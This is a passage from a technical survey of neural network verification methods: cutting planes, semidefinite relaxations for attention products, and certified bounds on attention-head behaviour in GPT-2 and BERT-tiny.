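The triangle relaxation treats each ReLU separately. Let h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with x₁ and x₂ between −1 and 1. The separate upper lines allow h₁ + h₂ to reach 3, but the true sum is at most x₁ + 1, which is at most 2. A multi-neuron relaxation adds inequalities that constrain small groups of units jointly, such as h₁ + h₂ ≤ x₁ + 1.

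*General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) allows such inequalities to link units in any layers. Its method, GCP-CROWN, also gives each uncertain ReLU a variable that is 1 if the unit is active and 0 if it is inactive. An integer-programming solver searches for extra inequalities, called cutting planes or cuts, that every valid combination of states satisfies. The verifier adds each cut to its backward pass with a nonnegative multiplier and tunes the multipliers by gradient descent. On one hard set of ReLU problems, GCP-CROWN verified twice as many cases as the best tool in the 2021 competition.

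A related method, BICCOS, learns cuts from conflicts. If the verifier has proved the case where unit 1 is active and unit 2 is inactive, no counterexample can have that combination. The cut z₁ ≤ z₂, where z₁ and z₂ now stand for the 0-or-1 variables, excludes that combination from the remaining cases.

The ReLUs in a transformer's feed-forward layers have two states, so both methods could in principle work there. Products and exponentials have no such states, and Zhang, Wang and colleagues warn that extending their method beyond piecewise-linear operations can be non-trivial. The state of the new ReLU records only which of two planes is lower. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues leave the vision-transformer results for GCP-CROWN and BICCOS blank. None of the papers discussed here reports trying cutting planes or multi-neuron relaxations on attention.

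A link between products would not need two states, however. The earlier example with two queries and two keys already supplies one:

q₁k₁ + q₁k₂ + q₂k₁ − q₂k₂ ≤ 2.

This inequality holds whenever all four entries lie between −1 and 1, while separate planes for each product allow a value of 4. A verifier could add the inequality as a cut, with a multiplier. No similar cut exists for two products that share only a query entry if their keys vary independently, because separate planes are then already as tight as possible.

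From the second layer on, though, keys at different positions depend on the same perturbed words. Suppose q, k₁ and k₂ each lie between −1 and 1, and the verifier can bound the difference between k₁ and k₂ by 0.2. Then qk₁ and qk₂ also differ by at most 0.2, but bounding each product with its own planes allows a difference of 2 when q, k₁ and k₂ are all 0. A cut that limits this difference could tighten the softmax bounds considerably, since softmax depends only on the differences between scores in a row, and those scores share a query.

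Products inside a single score can cancel too. If the query is (w, w) and the key is (v, −v), with w and v between −1 and 1, the score is always zero, but bounding each product with separate planes allows any score from −2 to 2.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* keeps these cancellations without cuts by storing products exactly in polynomial zonotopes. It tests whether each position in the first layer of a small transformer, with 16 numbers per position, still attends most to the same position under perturbation. At all six perturbation sizes, the method certified every case in which an attack had found no counterexample, which is the most any sound method could certify. CROWN certified about 28 percentage points fewer on average. The improvement suggests that linking products is worth trying in a linear verifier, but one would have to select which links to include because there are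 far too many to include them all.

### Semidefinite relaxations

Semidefinite relaxations are naturally suited to products. They express even h = ReLU(z) using a product, through the conditions h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h(h − z) = 0. The relaxation collects the network's numbers and the constant 1 in a vector v, then replaces every product vᵢvⱼ with an entry Vᵢⱼ of a matrix V, which makes all the conditions linear in V. It also requires V to be positive semidefinite, which means that Σ cᵢcⱼVᵢⱼ is nonnegative for every choice of coefficients cᵢ. True products satisfy this because the sum equals (Σ cᵢvᵢ)².

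The product of a query entry and a key entry is an entry of V, so an attention score is linear in V and needs no bounding planes. Division can also be written as a product, since r = 1/D means rD = 1. No finite set of polynomial equations describes the exponential, so a semidefinite verifier would need separate bounds for it, or a model that uses sparsemax instead of softmax.

The matrix condition also links products automatically. In the example with two queries and two keys, it lowers the bound from 4 to 2√2 (about 2.83), while the true maximum is 2. The bound drops because the entries of V behave like dot products of vectors of length at most 1. If a₁ and a₂ are the vectors that represent the keys, the sum is at most ‖a₁ + a₂‖ + ‖a₁ − a₂‖, which cannot exceed 2√2.

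*(DNN)²* (Zhang, Papalia and colleagues, 2026) uses a tighter version of the semidefinite relaxation, called a doubly non-negative relaxation. It writes the problem in nonnegative variables and requires their products to be nonnegative as well. In attention, the distances from x to the ends of its interval, x − l_x and u_x − x, are nonnegative variables. Requiring their products with the corresponding distances for y to be nonnegative gives the McCormick planes. A doubly non-negative relaxation that included these distances would therefore contain the McCormick planes for every pair of numbers, as well as the semidefinite condition.

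The obstacle to using this relaxation on attention is size. The tests in *(DNN)²* cover only feed-forward ReLU networks, most of them with random weights and two inputs. The relaxation gave the exact minimum in all but two instances, but on toy networks with k hidden layers of k units, the standard solver ran out of memory at k = 11, or 121 hidden units. A single attention head with 32 words and vectors of length 64 has 4,096 query and key entries, so the matrix of their pairwise products would have about 16.8 million entries, even without softmax. The attention scores use only 65,536 of these products.

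Writing V as YYᵀ, where Y has only two columns, saves memory. For the attention head, this replaces 16.8 million numbers with 8,192. But the problem is then no longer convex, so a solver can stop at a local minimum. Its value may be higher than the true minimum, so it is not a valid lower bound. Zhang, Papalia and colleagues therefore search for a separate proof that the solution is globally optimal. They found the optimum in 84 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the network, and their check never accepted a suboptimal solution. However, finding this proof means solving a semidefinite program as large as the original, and they leave a faster version to future work.

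*Order-2 Tightness of Block-Sparse SOS Relaxations for One-Layer ReLU Network Verification* (2026) covers a related family of relaxations, also for ReLU networks. None of the papers discussed here reports a semidefinite verifier for a transformer. A practical verifier of this kind would probably have to keep only selected products, as existing second-order cone relaxations do for other networks.

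### Certifying what an attention head does

Certified bounds can also describe what happens inside a model. Mechanistic interpretability explains a network by identifying what its parts do. For example, an attention head may attend to earlier copies of the current word. Researchers usually find such mechanisms by inspecting individual inputs, which doesn't show whether a mechanism still works when the input changes slightly.

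*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* extends such observations to a box around the original input, in which every number at every position can change by up to ε. It certifies three properties of an attention head:

- The head keeps attending most to the same position, or the same few positions.
- The total weight on chosen positions stays above a threshold.
- The entropy of the weights, which measures how widely the head spreads its attention, stays within a computed range.

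When the first property concerns a single position, the verifier does not need to bound softmax. Softmax preserves the order of the scores, so it is enough to prove that every rival's score stays below the highest one. In the first layer of a BERT-style model, the difference between two scores is a quadratic polynomial in the perturbation:

p(e) = c + Σ aₖeₖ + Σ Hₖₖeₖ² + Σ 2Hₖₗeₖeₗ, with each eₖ between −1 and 1,

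where the last sum runs over pairs with k < l. To bound p from above, the verifier starts with c and adds |aₖ| for every linear term, Hₖₖ for every square with a positive coefficient, and 2|Hₖₗ| for every pair. If the result is negative for every rival, the property holds throughout the box.

For deeper layers, the method relies on the sampled error estimate described earlier, so only the first-layer results are strict proofs. The table gives the percentage of cases certified. The attack column gives the percentage in which an attack found no counterexample, which is the most a sound method could certify.

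| Model | Property | ε | Certified | Attack failed | CROWN | Error bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Top position, layer 1 | 0.001 | 70.2 | 72.7 | 43.5 | Proved |
| GPT-2 small | Top position, layer 2 | 0.001 | 47.9 | 78.1 | 0.2 | Sampled |
| GPT-2 medium | Top position, layer 2 | 0.0005 | 41.1 | 90.9 | 0.8 | Sampled |
| BERT-tiny | Top position, layer 2 | 0.002 | 92.5 | 95.0 | 51.2 | Sampled |
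| BERT-tiny | Sentiment of sentence | 0.002 | 95.0 | 98.0 | – | Sampled |
| GPT-2 small | Next token | 0.001 | 92.0 | 96.0 | – | Sampled |
| GPT-2 small | Next token | 0.002 | 40.0 | 90.0 | – | Sampled |

GPT-2 small has 124 million parameters and GPT-2 medium has 355 million, far more than BuFFeT's largest encoder. But the perturbations, with ε from 0.001 to 0.002, are only 3 to 7 per cent of the distance to the nearest change of token, so these boxes contain no other real sentence.

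The most informative result concerns two heads in the first layer of GPT-2 small, which earlier research had identified as duplicate-token heads. The test used 60 sentences in which a name appears twice. Without perturbation, the first head attended as expected in all 60 and the second in 36. At ε = 0.0005, the method certified the first head's top position in every sentence, but the second head's in only one. At ε = 0.001, it certified the first head in 95 per cent of sentences and the second in none. Since this is the first layer, the successful certifications are proofs. The small gap between certification and attack in that layer suggests that the second head's attention can change in most of the sentences where certification failed, although the failures themselves do not prove it.

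The results for deeper layers need more caution. An earlier version multiplied part of the sampled error estimate for GPT-2's next token by a safety factor of 1.5, and an attack changed the predicted token in two cases that the method had certified. Raising the factor to 2 removed both errors but lowered the certified share at ε = 0.002 from 54 to 40 per cent. In the final tests on BERT-tiny and GPT-2, which covered 450 combinations of input and perturbation size, no attack contradicted a certificate. But the researchers chose the new factor after seeing the failures, so it might still be too small for other inputs.

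Results from a four-layer synthetic model are another reason for doubt. In the last layer at ε = 0.005, the method certified 85 per cent of 40 cases, but the attack had failed in only 80 per cent. If both figures cover the same cases, at least two certificates are false. The paper also derives a strict upper bound on the error and notes that the sampled estimate is at most 1.33 per cent of this bound in six tests. This doesn't validate the estimate, which could still be below the true error. In those tests, replacing the estimate with the strict bound would make the error term at least 75 times as large.

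The method also accepts regions other than boxes. One test on BERT-tiny used a region made up of five paraphrases of equal length and all the points between them. Both first-layer heads had passed every test in a small box, so the box did not distinguish them. In the paraphrase region, one head kept its top position in 43 to 57 per cent of cases and the other in 0 to 57 per cent, depending on the set of paraphrases.

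A final experiment used certified bounds to decide which of two heads to remove from a model with 1,218 parameters. The model had to find a repeated token, and removing either head left its ordinary accuracy unchanged. Gradients favoured removing one head because the loss barely responded to it. The certified bounds favoured removing the other because its attention hardly moved within the region, which suggested that it was not tracking the input. Over 20 training runs, accuracy under attack averaged 84.5 per cent when the bounds were used to choose the head and 78.5 per cent when gradients were used. Stable attention was a sign of an unimportant head on this task but evidence of a reliable mechanism in the GPT-2 test, so the same certificate can support opposite decisions depending on what the head is supposed to do.
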